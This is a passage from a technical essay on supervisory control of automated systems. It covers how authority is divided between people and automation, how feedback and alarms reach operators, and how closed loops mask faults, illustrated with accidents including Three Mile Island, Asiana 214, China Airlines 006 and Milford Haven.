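Both statements can be true, since a procedure that works early may fail once the forces have grown. Under the FAA's redesign, safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts once for each period of high angle of attack, and the trim switches no longer reset it. It stops at a position that leaves the pilots enough elevator movement to control the aircraft. Boeing's *737 Updates* adds that pilots can still override MCAS at any time. MCAS kept its authority over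 the actuator, but the new limits cover the total movement as well as each activation.

### Whether authority comes in blocks

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues object to dividing authority into blocks and assigning each one to a person or a machine. They consider levels of autonomy, such as Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, an incomplete basis for designing human-machine teams because the levels largely ignore how team members depend on one another. Someone who hands a task to a machine may still need to see what it is doing, predict what it will do next and be able to redirect it. The group's alternative, coactive design, starts with these dependencies.

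The Lion Air crash supports the objection. Officially, MCAS had one small task and the pilots had the rest, but the safety of MCAS depended on the pilots trimming back fully, and their trimming could work only if they knew that MCAS would start again. The first officer also took over the task of keeping the trim high enough, which was not on any list of duties.

Some actions need a single layer with final authority because there is no time to resolve a disagreement. In July 2002, two aircraft approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. Their collision-avoidance computers told one crew to climb and the other to descend, which would have separated them. An air traffic controller, who could not see these instructions, told the first crew to descend, and they obeyed him. The aircraft collided and 71 people died. International rules now require pilots to follow the computer's instruction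 even if it contradicts the controller's.

Each argument is strongest at a different stage. In the last seconds, one source of commands has to prevail, or the result may resemble the averaged steering that hits the obstacle. Before and after those seconds, the people and computers still need information about what the others are doing. At Überlingen, the controller would have had less reason to contradict the computers' instructions if he had been able to see them.

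### Authority by time available

This suggests that designers should compare the time available with the time a person needs to notice the problem, understand it and act, including any communication delay. The time available is the distance to harm divided by the speed of approach. If the person needs longer than that, a lower layer should hold authority over the actuator, within limits that people set beforehand. Otherwise, the person can keep authority.

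Suppose an operator on Earth drives a rover on the moon at 1.5 km/h, or 0.42 metres per second. The loop delay is 8 seconds, and the operator needs another 5 to notice a crater and decide to brake. The rover covers about 5.4 metres in those 13 seconds. If its sensors detect a crater within that distance plus its stopping distance, the rover has to brake by itself. The operator can deal with anything further away.

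The hardest quantity to estimate is the time a person needs to respond to a fault. Boeing's assessment assumed three seconds, but the crew of the flight before the Lion Air accident took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find the right switches. They reacted within seconds to the force on the column, but not to its cause. An estimate should therefore include the time to diagnose the fault as well as the first reaction, and should be based on ordinary crews who do not expect the fault.

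The rule also assumes that the faster layer has correct information. MCAS could act sooner than a pilot, but when one sensor was faulty, it acted wrongly just as quickly. A lower layer that can overrule a person needs an independent check on its measurements and a limit on its total effect.

The rule accounts for how fast a layer can act, but not for the harm an unnecessary action can do. A rover that brakes for a shadow loses a minute, and a reactor that shuts down without cause loses some production. Automatic authority is harder to justify for an action that nobody can undo, such as dropping a load into a crater, even when time is short. In such cases, it may be better to allow more time for the decision, for example by halving the rover's speed so that its operator has twice as long to decide.

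## Feedback: what the lower layers report to the supervisor

A rover operator's decisions depend on what the rover sends back, however much time the operator has to make them. In Sheridan's definition, the supervisor of a remote robot receives information about accomplishments, difficulties and concerns, and can ask for raw sensor data. These reports pass through several layers on the way up, and most of the original measurements are lost.

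### From the sensor to the person

Suppose the refinery furnace described earlier heats oil in four parallel tubes, with a thermometer at the end of each. A metal sleeve protects each thermometer but takes time to warm up. If the sleeve's time constant is 30 seconds and the oil is warming by 0.2 °C per second, the reading lags by 30 seconds and is 6 °C too low.

The local controller takes ten readings a second from each sensor and uses them all. The upper computer might store only one average for every six seconds. If the pressure in the fuel line doubles for one second, the stored average rises by only a sixth, so an engineer looking at the graph later sees a small bump. Storing the highest and lowest reading of each period would preserve the spike.

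The summary display condenses the data further. Suppose three tubes deliver oil at 350 °C and the fourth, which is partly blocked, delivers it at 390 °C. If the screen shows only the average, the operator sees 360 °C, which looks like a slightly warm furnace. An operator who checks this screen every five minutes sees a change, on average, two and a half minutes after it appears.

The computer calculates some of the numbers on the screen instead of reading them from a sensor. For example, it might use the temperatures and flows to calculate how much solid carbon has built up inside the tubes, and display the result in the same style as a measurement. Where measurements are noisy or conflict, Sheridan suggests that the computer combine them into a best estimate. The full result is a probability for every possible state, but he cites research in which people could not take in that much detail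 and reduced it to averages or single values. The designer therefore has to decide how much of the uncertainty to show.

Most of this loss is deliberate. A plant with 500 such sensors produces 5,000 readings a second, far more than anyone could read. The loose coupling between layers that Sheridan and Hennessy describe spares the supervisor this detail in normal operation. When something fails, the supervisor may need what the lower layers left out, such as the temperature of the fourth tube. Sheridan and Hennessy conclude that designers have to provide aids for abnormal conditions.

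### Command, position, state, mode and intention

A display can show five different things about a piece of automatic equipment. The table uses a valve that drains a tank.

| What the display shows | Example | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Command sent | The computer has sent the signal to close | The valve may have stuck |
| Actuator's position | A switch on the valve stem reads "shut" | The valve may leak, or the stem may have broken away from the part that blocks the pipe |
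| State of the process | A flow meter in the drain pipe reads zero | The meter may have failed |
| Active mode | The valve is under automatic level control | The operator may misremember what this mode does |
| Automation's intention | The controller will open the valve when the level reaches 3 metres | Another layer, or a fault, may prevent it |

A panel that reads "valve closed" could be reporting any of the first three. A computer that works open loop can report only the command, whereas one that closes its loop through the flow meter can report the result. The supervisor sees both on the same screen, so the difficulty Sheridan and Hennessy noted, of not knowing which kind of control is at work, extends to the reports. For example, when SUPERMAN's arm finished its routine, the operator could conclude only that the program had reached its last line, since no sensor had detected the box.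 Wording such as "close signal sent" would at least show the operator what kind of evidence the message is based on.

Sheridan and Hennessy also include a diagram of overlapping regions that compares what the person knows about the lower computers with what the upper computer's model of them contains.

| Who knows about this part of the system | What follows |
|---|---|
| Person and upper computer | They can cooperate effectively |
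| Upper computer only | If it uses this region without explanation, the person takes its actions for errors |
| Person only, and imperfectly | The person has to override the automation by hand, sometimes with unwelcome side effects |
| Neither | As far as both are concerned, an incident here "cannot happen" |

The diagram suggests addressing the region known only to the computer by informing the person of the available options. No comparable remedy exists for the region unknown to both, because a computer cannot report a condition that its designers left out of its model.

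### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was running at 97 per cent power. At 36 seconds past four in the morning, the pumps that fed water to its steam generators began to stop. With less heat leaving the reactor, the pressure in its cooling circuit rose to about 155 bar, 7 bar above normal. A relief valve opened as designed and released steam and water into a drain tank. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and the pressure fell. The relief valve should have closed at 152 bar, 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open.

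A light on the control panel indicated that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. The plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. The light responded only to the control signal, not to a sensor on the valve. Coolant escaped for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until the operators closed a backup valve.

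The operators could have discovered the leak from the amount of water in the reactor, but no instrument measured it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that they had to judge the level in the core from the level in the pressurizer. This tank is connected to the cooling circuit and normally holds the circuit's only pocket of steam. As long as the water boils nowhere else, a high level in the tank means that the circuit is full.

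The level in the pressurizer was rising, partly because the coolant was heating up and expanding. The operators had learned in training to avoid overfilling the circuit, so about four and a half minutes into the accident they cut the emergency injection of water from roughly 3.8 cubic metres a minute to less than 0.4. A minute later, water began to boil in the reactor. The steam pushed water into the pressurizer and raised its level further while the reactor was losing coolant. In the first 100 minutes the circuit lost about 120 cubic metres, more than a third of its contents, at an average of 1.2 cubic metres a minute. The full injection flow could have replaced this loss three times over.

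The NRC calls the other instruments inadequate or misleading, but several of them did give signs of the leak:

- A plant procedure treated 93 °C in the drain pipe as a sign of an open relief valve. The pipe was often nearly that hot because a valve leaked slightly, so the shift supervisor attributed a reading he remembered as about 110 °C to leftover heat. The recorded temperature reached 141 °C.
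- At 4:11 an alarm indicated a high water level in the sump of the reactor building. The operators did not connect it with the relief valve.
- About 32 minutes into the accident, thermometers at the core's outlet went past the top of their range, 371 °C. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, the staff blamed failed instruments.

The misleading light explains how the mistake began better than it explains why it lasted so long. Suppose an operator who has seen the light thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the valve is open (odds of 1 to 99), and that each of the three signs is five times as likely with the valve open as with it shut. One sign raises the probability to about 5 per cent, which is easy to dismiss. If the signs are independent, all three multiply the odds by 125 and raise the probability to 56 per cent. The operators explained the signs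 away one at a time, and no display showed them together. By 6:48, as much as two thirds of the core's height may have been above the water.

### The autothrottle on Asiana 214

At Three Mile Island, an indicator light showed that the relief valve had been commanded to close, but the operators needed to know whether it had actually closed. On Asiana Airlines Flight 214, the displays correctly showed the airspeed and the autothrottle mode, but the crew missed both.

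Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, was approaching San Francisco in good visibility on 6 July 2013. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the approach. The aircraft was too high, and to descend faster the pilot flying selected "flight level change", an autopilot mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has set. NTSB investigator William Bramble told the Flight Safety Foundation that the pilot had apparently forgotten setting 3,000 feet less than a minute earlier, in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that altitude, so the autopilot began a climb. The pilot disconnected it and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle, which normally moves these levers to maintain a selected speed, changed to a mode labelled HOLD.

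In HOLD, the autothrottle's motors disengage and the thrust stays wherever the pilot puts the levers. Cox, another NTSB investigator, explains that Boeing created the mode so that pilots could adjust the thrust temporarily without disengaging the autothrottle. HOLD opened the speed loop, so the selected speed of 137 knots remained as a set point, but no controller was acting on it.

None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the mode change. The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle would resume controlling the speed after his adjustment, and that its automatic engagement feature would in any case keep the aircraft from flying too slowly. That feature does not work in HOLD mode. Investigators found similar gaps in other Asiana pilots' understanding.

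The crew also came close to restoring the speed loop by accident. The 777 has two flight directors, one for each pilot, which display steering cues. If both are off while the autopilot is off, the autothrottle returns to speed mode. Many Asiana pilots had an informal practice of switching both off and then turning one back on. On this flight, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the two switches were never off at the same moment. If they had been, the autothrottle would have maintained 137 knots.

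At 500 feet the speed had just fallen to 137 knots, but the levers were still at idle and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. The airline's rules required the crew to abandon such an approach. They noticed they were low and slow at about 200 feet, but did not try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away. According to slides NTSB investigators prepared for the board's meeting on the accident, the monitoring pilot called "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots. Lift varies with the square of speed, so a wing produces about 36 per cent less lift at 110 knots than at 137 knots at the same angle of attack. The aircraft struck the seawall in front of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died.

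The word HOLD names a mode, and the pilot must remember its consequence. A message such as "speed not controlled" would have stated it. The NTSB found that the complexity of the automatic systems, and poor descriptions of them in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, made a mode error more likely. It also attributed the crew's poor monitoring of the airspeed to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. A better label would not have removed those causes. The crews of the crashed 737 MAX aircraft had less information, because no display named MCAS when it acted.

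### Alarm floods

An alarm is meant to bring a measurement to the supervisor's attention without the supervisor having to ask for it. But a single failure can push many measurements past their limits. When a pump stops, the flow and pressure after it fall, the level in one vessel rises and the level in another drops, and each of these changes can set off its own alarm. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off within minutes. Craig Faust, an operator there, later said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel.

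On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that a control valve was shut while the control system indicated that it was open. As at Three Mile Island, the commanded position was confused with the valve's actual state. The control panel's graphics gave no adequate overview of the process, and the number of alarms made the operators less effective.

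In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. If an operator needs 30 seconds to read an alarm, understand it and respond, 275 alarms require about 137 minutes of work. The operators had 22 minutes between them, enough for 44 alarms. Priorities were little help in choosing which ones to answer, because the system gave high priority to 87 per cent of its alarms.

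Industry guidance now sets numerical targets for alarms. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) guide and the American standard ISA-18.2 both treat an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes as acceptable in steady operation, and about two as the most an operator can manage. Under ISA-18.2, a flood begins when an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes. At Milford Haven, each operator received about 125 in ten minutes, assuming the alarms were shared equally. EEMUA also recommends giving high priority to only about 5 per cent of alarms.

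Engineers can reduce the number of alarms in several ways. If a temperature hovers around its limit of 90 °C, the same alarm may start and stop repeatedly. A designer can prevent this by keeping the alarm on until the temperature falls below 88 °C. A program can also suppress alarms that usually follow from another, such as the low-flow alarm after a pump has stopped. This method depends on a model of the plant. If a pipe breaks just after the pump stops, the program may suppress the low-flow alarm that would have revealed the break.

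### Poor feedback or too much automation

Accidents like these led many engineers to argue that automation itself was the problem. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, had argued in a paper on the "ironies of automation" that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them (Bainbridge (1983)). Donald Norman, an American cognitive scientist, accepted much of this analysis but blamed inadequate feedback and interaction in *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman (1989)), which a Royal Society journal published in 1990. He argued that the automation of the day was intelligent enough to take over a person's work but not to handle every abnormality or keep people informed, so designers should make it either less intelligent or more intelligent.

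Norman compares a flight on which the captain hands control to the autopilot with one on which the captain hands it to the first officer. From the captain's point of view, both flights are automated. If a fuel leak makes one wing lighter, the autopilot only turns the control wheel a little further to compensate, but a first officer who had to keep correcting would probably mention it. The captain is equally out of the loop on both flights, so the difference is whether anyone tells the captain about the corrections.

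One of Norman's cases involves no automation. A commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated and the first officer failed to realise it. The captain rarely answered the first officer's calls even on ordinary flights, so his silence did not signal a problem. In a simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to become incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

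Norman also explains why designers leave feedback out. An engineer building a device to control some function is finished when the device works, and it can work without informing anyone. The need for feedback arises only when something happens that the device cannot handle.

Norman's own evidence creates a difficulty, however, because he concedes that in the fuel-leak case the feedback was available and nobody attended to it properly. The case comes from an airline captain's report. The autopilot physically turned the control wheel, and all three crew members could have seen it, but they noticed only after the second officer, who monitored the fuel gauges, pointed out a discrepancy. When Norman took part in an informal re-enactment in a simulator, the second officer again missed the wheel turning, although he had read the incident report. The drain-pipe temperature at Three Mile Island and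 the airspeed on Asiana 214 are further examples of available feedback that was not properly attended to.

If feedback counts as adequate only when somebody notices it, no accident could count against Norman's argument, because every missed signal would confirm it. A testable version would predict that crews detect the same fault more often when the same information reaches them in another form, such as a spoken remark. Norman was planning a formal experiment of this kind, based on his two imaginary flights. The re-enactment fits the prediction but cannot establish it, because it was a single trial with no comparison.

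Asiana 214 also weakens the comparison with a human first officer, because human crews only sometimes give the running commentary that Norman wants from machines. Three pilots were in the cockpit, and the one flying probably did not announce that he had selected flight level change, although the airline's procedures required it. The monitoring pilot was probably attending to the flaps at that moment.

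In a later essay on automated cars, Norman summarised his old paper differently, writing that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because supervisors learn to expect it to work and become complacent. This version gives the amount of automation a larger role and agrees with the NTSB's finding about reliance. The cases in this section support a combination of the two views. Poor displays started the error at Three Mile Island and allowed the one on Asiana 214, but then a false belief about what the automation was doing led people to overlook or explain away correct readings.

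### Sensing the outcome

The most direct remedy for a light that shows only the command sent to a valve is to measure what the valve did. After Three Mile Island, American regulators required plants to show the actual position of their relief valves. A sensor in the drain pipe gives better evidence than a switch on the valve because it can detect flow, including a leak through a valve that has closed properly. Each extra sensor can also fail, and at Three Mile Island the staff wrongly blamed sensors that were working.

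Comparing measurements can help when a single sensor is in doubt. Suppose liquid flows into a vessel at 40 cubic metres an hour, the panel shows the outlet valve open and passing the same amount, and the contents grow by 10 cubic metres in 15 minutes. The inflow over that time is also 10 cubic metres, so nothing is leaving, despite the panel's reading. A display that did this calculation continuously would have been useful at Milford Haven, where liquid kept entering a vessel whose outlet was shut.

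In response to Three Mile Island, the NRC's *Task I.D* also required reviews of control-room design and a console that displays the plant's safety parameters. The console lets an operator see pressure and temperature side by side, instead of scattered across the control room, and compare them with the conditions under which water boils.

### Access to the lower layers

Sheridan and Hennessy recommend offering alternative displays. Some would let the operator deal directly with the details of the task, and others would work through an intelligent intermediary, which they call "an honest and trustworthy broker". For the furnace, an operator could select the average of 360 °C and see the four temperatures used to calculate it.

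An operator has little reason to open the details behind a normal-looking summary, so the summary has to show when they are worth checking. If the furnace screen showed the range, 350 to 390 °C, beside the average, the blocked tube would stand out without any extra action.

Access to details also affects trust. According to Sheridan and Hennessy, operators who distrust a system may spend much of their time checking its low-level functions, and will eventually prefer to do the task themselves. Their behavior depends on how trustworthy they perceive the system to be, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. Showing more of a system's workings need not increase trust, and a display that reveals a weak component ought to reduce it. Sheridan and Hennessy expect trust to become more appropriate with time if the system gives reasonable feedback.

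### Predictive displays

A display can also show where the process is heading. Besides the predicted arm drawn over a delayed picture, Sheridan describes a simulator for use during the work. The operator tries commands on a model of the machine, watches the result, and sends them to the real machine only when satisfied. The model can follow the real machine's movements, so each trial starts from the machine's current position. A pilot who had tried flight level change on such a model would have seen the aircraft climb.

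Predictions that extend the present trend are simpler and already common. The 777's speed scale has an arrow that points to the speed expected in ten seconds. On Asiana 214, the speed fell by about a knot a second below 500 feet, so the arrow would have pointed to roughly 127 knots while the speed was still 137. The crew did not react to it in time, which suggests that crews also need an alert when a predicted value crosses a dangerous limit.

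The aircraft had a low-speed alert, but its designers intended it to prevent stalls in cruise. The NTSB proposed one for the approach that would account for speed, altitude and engine response time. If the engines take eight seconds to go from idle to full thrust, an aircraft descending at 1,200 feet per minute loses 160 feet in that time. An alert at 100 feet would therefore come too late, while the same speed at 2,000 feet leaves room to recover. An alert early enough for the worst case will also sound on some approaches that the crew would have corrected anyway, and if that happens often, pilots will learn to ignore it.

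## How closed loops hide faults and how machines find them

A cruise control corrects for a dragging brake the same way it corrects for a hill. Engineers call this fault masking, because the loop compensates for the fault and the controlled quantity still looks normal.

### The arithmetic of masking

Suppose a controller sends a command u to a pump, and a meter measures the flow y. Once the flow has settled, y = g·u, where the gain g is the flow that the pump delivers per unit of command. The controller has an integral term, so it can come to rest only when y equals the set point r, which requires

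u = r/g

With a set point of 10 and a healthy gain of 1, the command is 10. If the pump wears until its gain is 0.6, an unchanged command would deliver a flow of 6. The controller instead raises the command to 10/0.6 = 16.7, and the meter reads 10 again.

This works until the command reaches its limit. If u cannot exceed 20, the pump can deliver at most 20g, so the flow drops below 10 only when g falls below 0.5.

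| Gain g | Command u | Flow y | Spare command left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 12.5 | 10 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 16.7 | 10 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | None |
| 0.4 | 20 | 8 | None |

If the gain falls by 0.01 an hour, the meter reads 10 for 50 hours and then begins to drop. The command rises during those 50 hours, slowly at first, using up the first half of its spare range in 33 hours and the second half in 17.

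A sudden fault disturbs the flow only briefly. If the gain drops from 1 to 0.6 at once, the flow drops from 10 to 6. A controller that raises the command by 0.5 units per second for each unit of error brings the flow back to within 0.2 of its target in ten seconds. An upper computer that reads the meter once a minute would probably miss the dip.

Early signs of a worn pump appear in the controller's effort, u, which a summary display may omit because the operator's target is a flow. A controller without an integral term, like SUPERMAN's joint circuits, hides less of a fault.

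Sensor faults are more dangerous because the controller holds the meter reading at 10, not the flow itself. If the meter reads 20 per cent low, the controller raises the true flow to 12.5, which gives a reading of 10. The command u is then 12.5, the same as with a healthy meter and a pump gain of 0.8. From u alone, an engineer could tell that something had changed, but not whether the flow was correct.

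### China Airlines 006

The China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985 had been using up its spare control in this way. On Flight 006 from Taipei to Los Angeles, the outermost engine on the right stopped responding to its throttle at 41,000 feet, and the flight engineer told the captain. The crew knew that the engine had failed, but the autopilot's compensation hid how little control was left.

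The left side had more thrust than the right, so the aircraft tended to turn and roll right. Pilots normally counter this with the rudder, which the autopilot could not move. The autopilot instead kept the wings nearly level with the ailerons and spoilers, which are movable panels on the wings, and the captain's control wheel turned left as it did so. The bank angle corresponds to the pump's flow, and the wheel angle, which was limited to 22.9 degrees, corresponds to the pump's command. The flight recorder readings below are from the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986).

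| Time | Wheel, to the left | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9°, the limit | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | About 22.9° | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° | 64° right |

The engine had been producing little thrust since about 10:11, and it flamed out completely at 10:12:42. By 10:14:33 the airspeed had fallen from 251 knots to 225. The force from an aileron at a given angle varies roughly with the square of the airspeed, so each degree of wheel now had about a fifth less effect, like a pump losing gain. The compensation also slowed the aircraft further because, as the NTSB explains, countering the roll without the rudder makes an aircraft slip sideways, which adds drag.

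Until the wheel reached its limit, the captain's attitude indicator showed level wings or a slight bank to the left, and the heading changed by only about 4 degrees in nearly three minutes. The wheel showed the trouble, but it was outside his regular scan and his hands were not on it. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control".

Masking does not explain the last minute, because the attitude indicator showed the aircraft banking to the right from 10:13:58. The captain was watching the airspeed indicator right beside it. He disconnected the autopilot at 10:14:50 to lower the nose faster, without realising how far the aircraft had rolled. The NTSB gave his preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

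A procedure in Boeing's training manual would have exposed the hidden effort. After an engine failure with the autopilot on, the pilot was to add thrust, adjust the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred, and only then disconnect the autopilot. The wheel's displacement from centre indicates how hard the autopilot is working.

### Ice at Roselawn and Detroit

American Eagle Flight 4184, an ATR 72 turboprop, crashed at Roselawn, Indiana, on 31 October 1994, killing all 68 people on board. It had been circling for 39 minutes with the autopilot on, waiting to land at Chicago and passing in and out of freezing drizzle. Rubber boots on the front edges of the wings inflated to crack off ice, but the drizzle's large drops froze into a ridge behind the boots, in front of the ailerons.

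According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996), the pilots remarked on ice about nine minutes and again about two minutes before they lost control, but they did not know about the ridge or what it could do. As the flaps retracted during a descent, the wings met the air at a steeper angle, and the airflow behind the ridge separated from the right wing. The air then pushed the ailerons away from neutral instead of back towards it, and within about half a second they had moved to 13.43 degrees out of a possible 14. The autopilot disconnected because the ailerons had moved faster than it allowed, and within seconds the aircraft had banked 77 degrees to the right.

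The evidence for masking is weaker here than on Flight 006. The 747's wheel angle grew for more than two minutes, whereas the NTSB's summary of the Roselawn accident describes no gradual increase in the autopilot's effort. The recorder data showed two small increases in drag, about 24 and 6 minutes before the upset. In earlier incidents with ATR aircraft, ice had slowed the aircraft so much that pilots could normally recognise the problem. The FAA's *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212* explains that the agency later prohibited use of the autopilot in severe icing because it "may mask tactile cues" to changes in handling. That is a good reason for the rule, but it does not show that the crew of Flight 4184 would have felt a warning through the wheel.

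Comair Flight 3272, which crashed near Detroit in 1997, is a clearer case of an autopilot masking the effects of ice. According to the NTSB's *Comair Findings*, a thin, rough layer of ice that the pilots may not have been able to see gradually degraded the wings' performance while the autopilot flew a series of descents and turns. In the last turn, to the left, the autopilot applied increasing force to the right on the wheel to keep the aircraft from banking too far. The NTSB judged that pilots flying by hand would probably have felt this force and sped up or taken other action.

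### Idle parts, upstream causes and overload

A fault can also escape notice because the faulty part is not in use. Flight 006's engine had a fuel control with about 0.004 inches of total wear, which supplied too little fuel when the engine accelerated. The fault mattered most when the engine had to speed up from near idle at high altitude while the air-conditioning system drew air from it. The same engine had lost thrust on two flights in the previous four days, and both times it had restarted at a lower altitude. After the second flight, mechanics ran it on the ground and recorded normal results.

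That fault was also upstream of its symptoms. The crew saw that the engine did not respond to its throttle, and the mechanics replaced filters, a controller for the engine's vanes and an air-fuel converter. Investigators found the wear only when they took the main fuel control apart. In the pump example, a clogged filter in front of the pump would also produce misleading symptoms. The flow per unit of command would fall, the controller would raise the command, and the pump would appear to be wearing out.

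Overload hides faults from both people and computers. While the 747 was falling, air traffic controllers called it six times in 75 seconds and got no answer. Designers often give a computer's diagnostic programs low priority so that the programs cannot delay the control loops. On an aircraft like NASA's 737, such a program would run least when the computer was busiest.

### Checks in the task-interactive computer

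The task-interactive computer has the most recent measurements, so the fastest checks should run there. A range check rejects a reading that the process could not produce, such as an oil temperature of −200 °C, which usually means a broken wire. A rate check rejects a change that is too fast to be real. A watchdog timer detects when a program has stopped. The program must restart the timer every cycle, and if it fails to, the timer reboots the computer or moves the outputs to a safe state.

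These checks miss a wrong value that looks plausible, and a program that restarts its timer on time while calculating wrong results. Flight 006's dead engine produced a plausible wrong value on the gauge that showed the ratio of the pressure at the back of the engine to the pressure at the front. The reading fell to about 0.7 after the flame-out, but within half a minute it returned to about 1.0, close to its earlier value, because air spilling out of the inlet disturbed the front probe. A range check would have accepted that reading.

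Another check caught the failure. When the rear compressor slowed to 42 per cent of its rated speed, the engine's generator disconnected automatically and lit a warning light. Wind alone turns a dead engine's compressor at only about 31 to 35 per cent.

In the pump example, a low-flow alarm at 8 sounds only when the gain has fallen below 0.4. An alarm on the command at 15 sounds much earlier, when the gain falls below 0.67. But it also gives false alarms when a healthy pump has to work harder against higher pressure in the pipe.

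Sounding an alarm only after several bad readings in a row prevents many false alarms. Suppose noise pushes one reading in a hundred past a limit, and the computer takes ten readings a second. An alarm that sounds at every such reading would give about six false alarms a minute. If it sounds only after three in a row, and the errors are independent, it gives a false alarm about once in 28 hours. A real fault then takes 0.3 seconds to raise the alarm instead of 0.1. In practice, noise often comes in bursts, so the improvement is smaller.

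A quick check may still leave too little time for a response. The autopilot at Roselawn correctly detected a problem and disconnected about half a second after the ailerons began to move. But it could only return control to the pilots, who needed about 60 pounds of force on the wheel to keep the wings level.

### Residuals from a model

A residual is the difference between a measurement and the value that a model of the healthy machine predicts. A healthy pump has a gain of 1, so the model predicts a flow equal to the command:

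residual = y − u = 10 − 10/g

With a healthy pump, the residual (flow minus command) is 0. If the pump's gain falls to 0.6, the control loop raises the command to 16.7 to keep the flow at its target of 10, and the residual becomes −6.7. Without the loop, the command would have stayed at 10 and the flow would have dropped to 6, a residual of −4. The loop hides the fault from anyone watching only the flow, but it gives a program that compares the flow with the command a larger residual to detect.

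The program needs both the flow and the command to calculate this residual. If the advising part of Sheridan's upper computer receives the flow but not the command, it cannot do so, however good its model is.

Noise determines how small a fault the program can find. Suppose the program calculates the residual once a second, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table compares three rules for raising an alarm.

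| Rule | Loss of gain at which the residual reaches the threshold | False alarms | Time to gather the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One residual beyond −1 | 9% | 82 an hour | 1 s |
| One residual beyond −2 | 17% | About 3 a day | 1 s |
| Average of 16 residuals beyond −0.5 | 5% | One in 6 days | 16 s |

Averaging readings finds smaller faults with fewer false alarms, but it takes longer. A designer can combine a high threshold on single readings, to catch large faults, with a low threshold on averages, to catch slow wear.

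A residual shows that the machine's behavior differs from the model's prediction, but not why. If the pump is healthy but extra pressure in the pipe reduces the flow by 6.7 units, the controller again raises the command to 16.7 and the residual is again −6.7. Changing the set point can distinguish the two causes. At a set point of 5, the worn pump needs a command of 8.3, so its residual shrinks to −3.3. The healthy pump working against the pressure needs 11.7, so its residual stays at −6.7. Such a test can also exercise a normally idle part, though it briefly disturbs the process.

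Many lower computers already have the model needed to detect faults, because they run a Kalman filter that predicts each measurement before it arrives. But engineers sometimes let the model adjust itself to recent data. If it adjusts to a pump gain of 0.6, its predictions become accurate and the residual returns to zero, so the model hides the fault just as the control loop does. Comparing the adjusted gain with the pump's gain when new reveals the fault.

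A very simple model would have been enough to detect the fault on Flight 006. In level cruise with the rudder set correctly, the control wheel should be near the centre. An alarm set at 15 degrees of wheel would have sounded by 10:13:10, at least 33 seconds before the autopilot reached its control limit and 100 seconds before the captain disconnected it. To avoid false alarms in turbulence, designers could delay the alarm until the wheel had been past 15 degrees for ten seconds, which would still leave more than 20 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit.

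### Comparison in the human-interactive computer

An upper computer that supervises several similar machines can compare them without a detailed model. Suppose three identical pumps each hold a flow of 10, and their commands are 10.2, 9.9 and 16.7. The third pump stands out because its command is far above the median of 10.2. If the pressure rises in all three pipes, all three commands go up together, so the comparison raises no alarm, whereas checking each pump's residual would have raised three.

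For the same reason, comparison misses faults that the machines share, such as a bad batch of bearings or an error in the software that runs on all of them. It also gives false alarms when the machines have different duties. It is slower than a local check because the upper computer contacts each machine only at intervals. If it reaches each pump every 20 seconds and requires three successive disagreements, the alarm comes at least 40 seconds after the first disagreement.

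Comparison can also mislead someone who starts from the wrong reference. During Flight 006's dive, the three good engines had gone back to about idle, and their pressure gauges fell to between 1.1 and 1.2. The failed engine's gauge read nearly the same. The flight engineer knew that this engine had failed, saw the other three match it, and concluded that all four were out. The aircraft still had normal electrical power, which should have suggested that some engines were running. But the generator panel was behind and to the right of him, and the force of the pull-out was pressing his head against the centre console.

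The upper computer can hide a fault that a lower one no longer can. Suppose a program has to keep the total flow of the three pumps at 30, and the third pump's gain falls to 0.4. That pump reaches its limit and delivers only 8, so the program raises the set points of the other two to 11, which brings the total back to 30. An operator who watches only the total sees no change, but the plant has lost the third pump's reserve and the other two are wearing out faster. As at the level below, the remedy is for the program to report how it has divided the work as well as the total.

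### Independent protection

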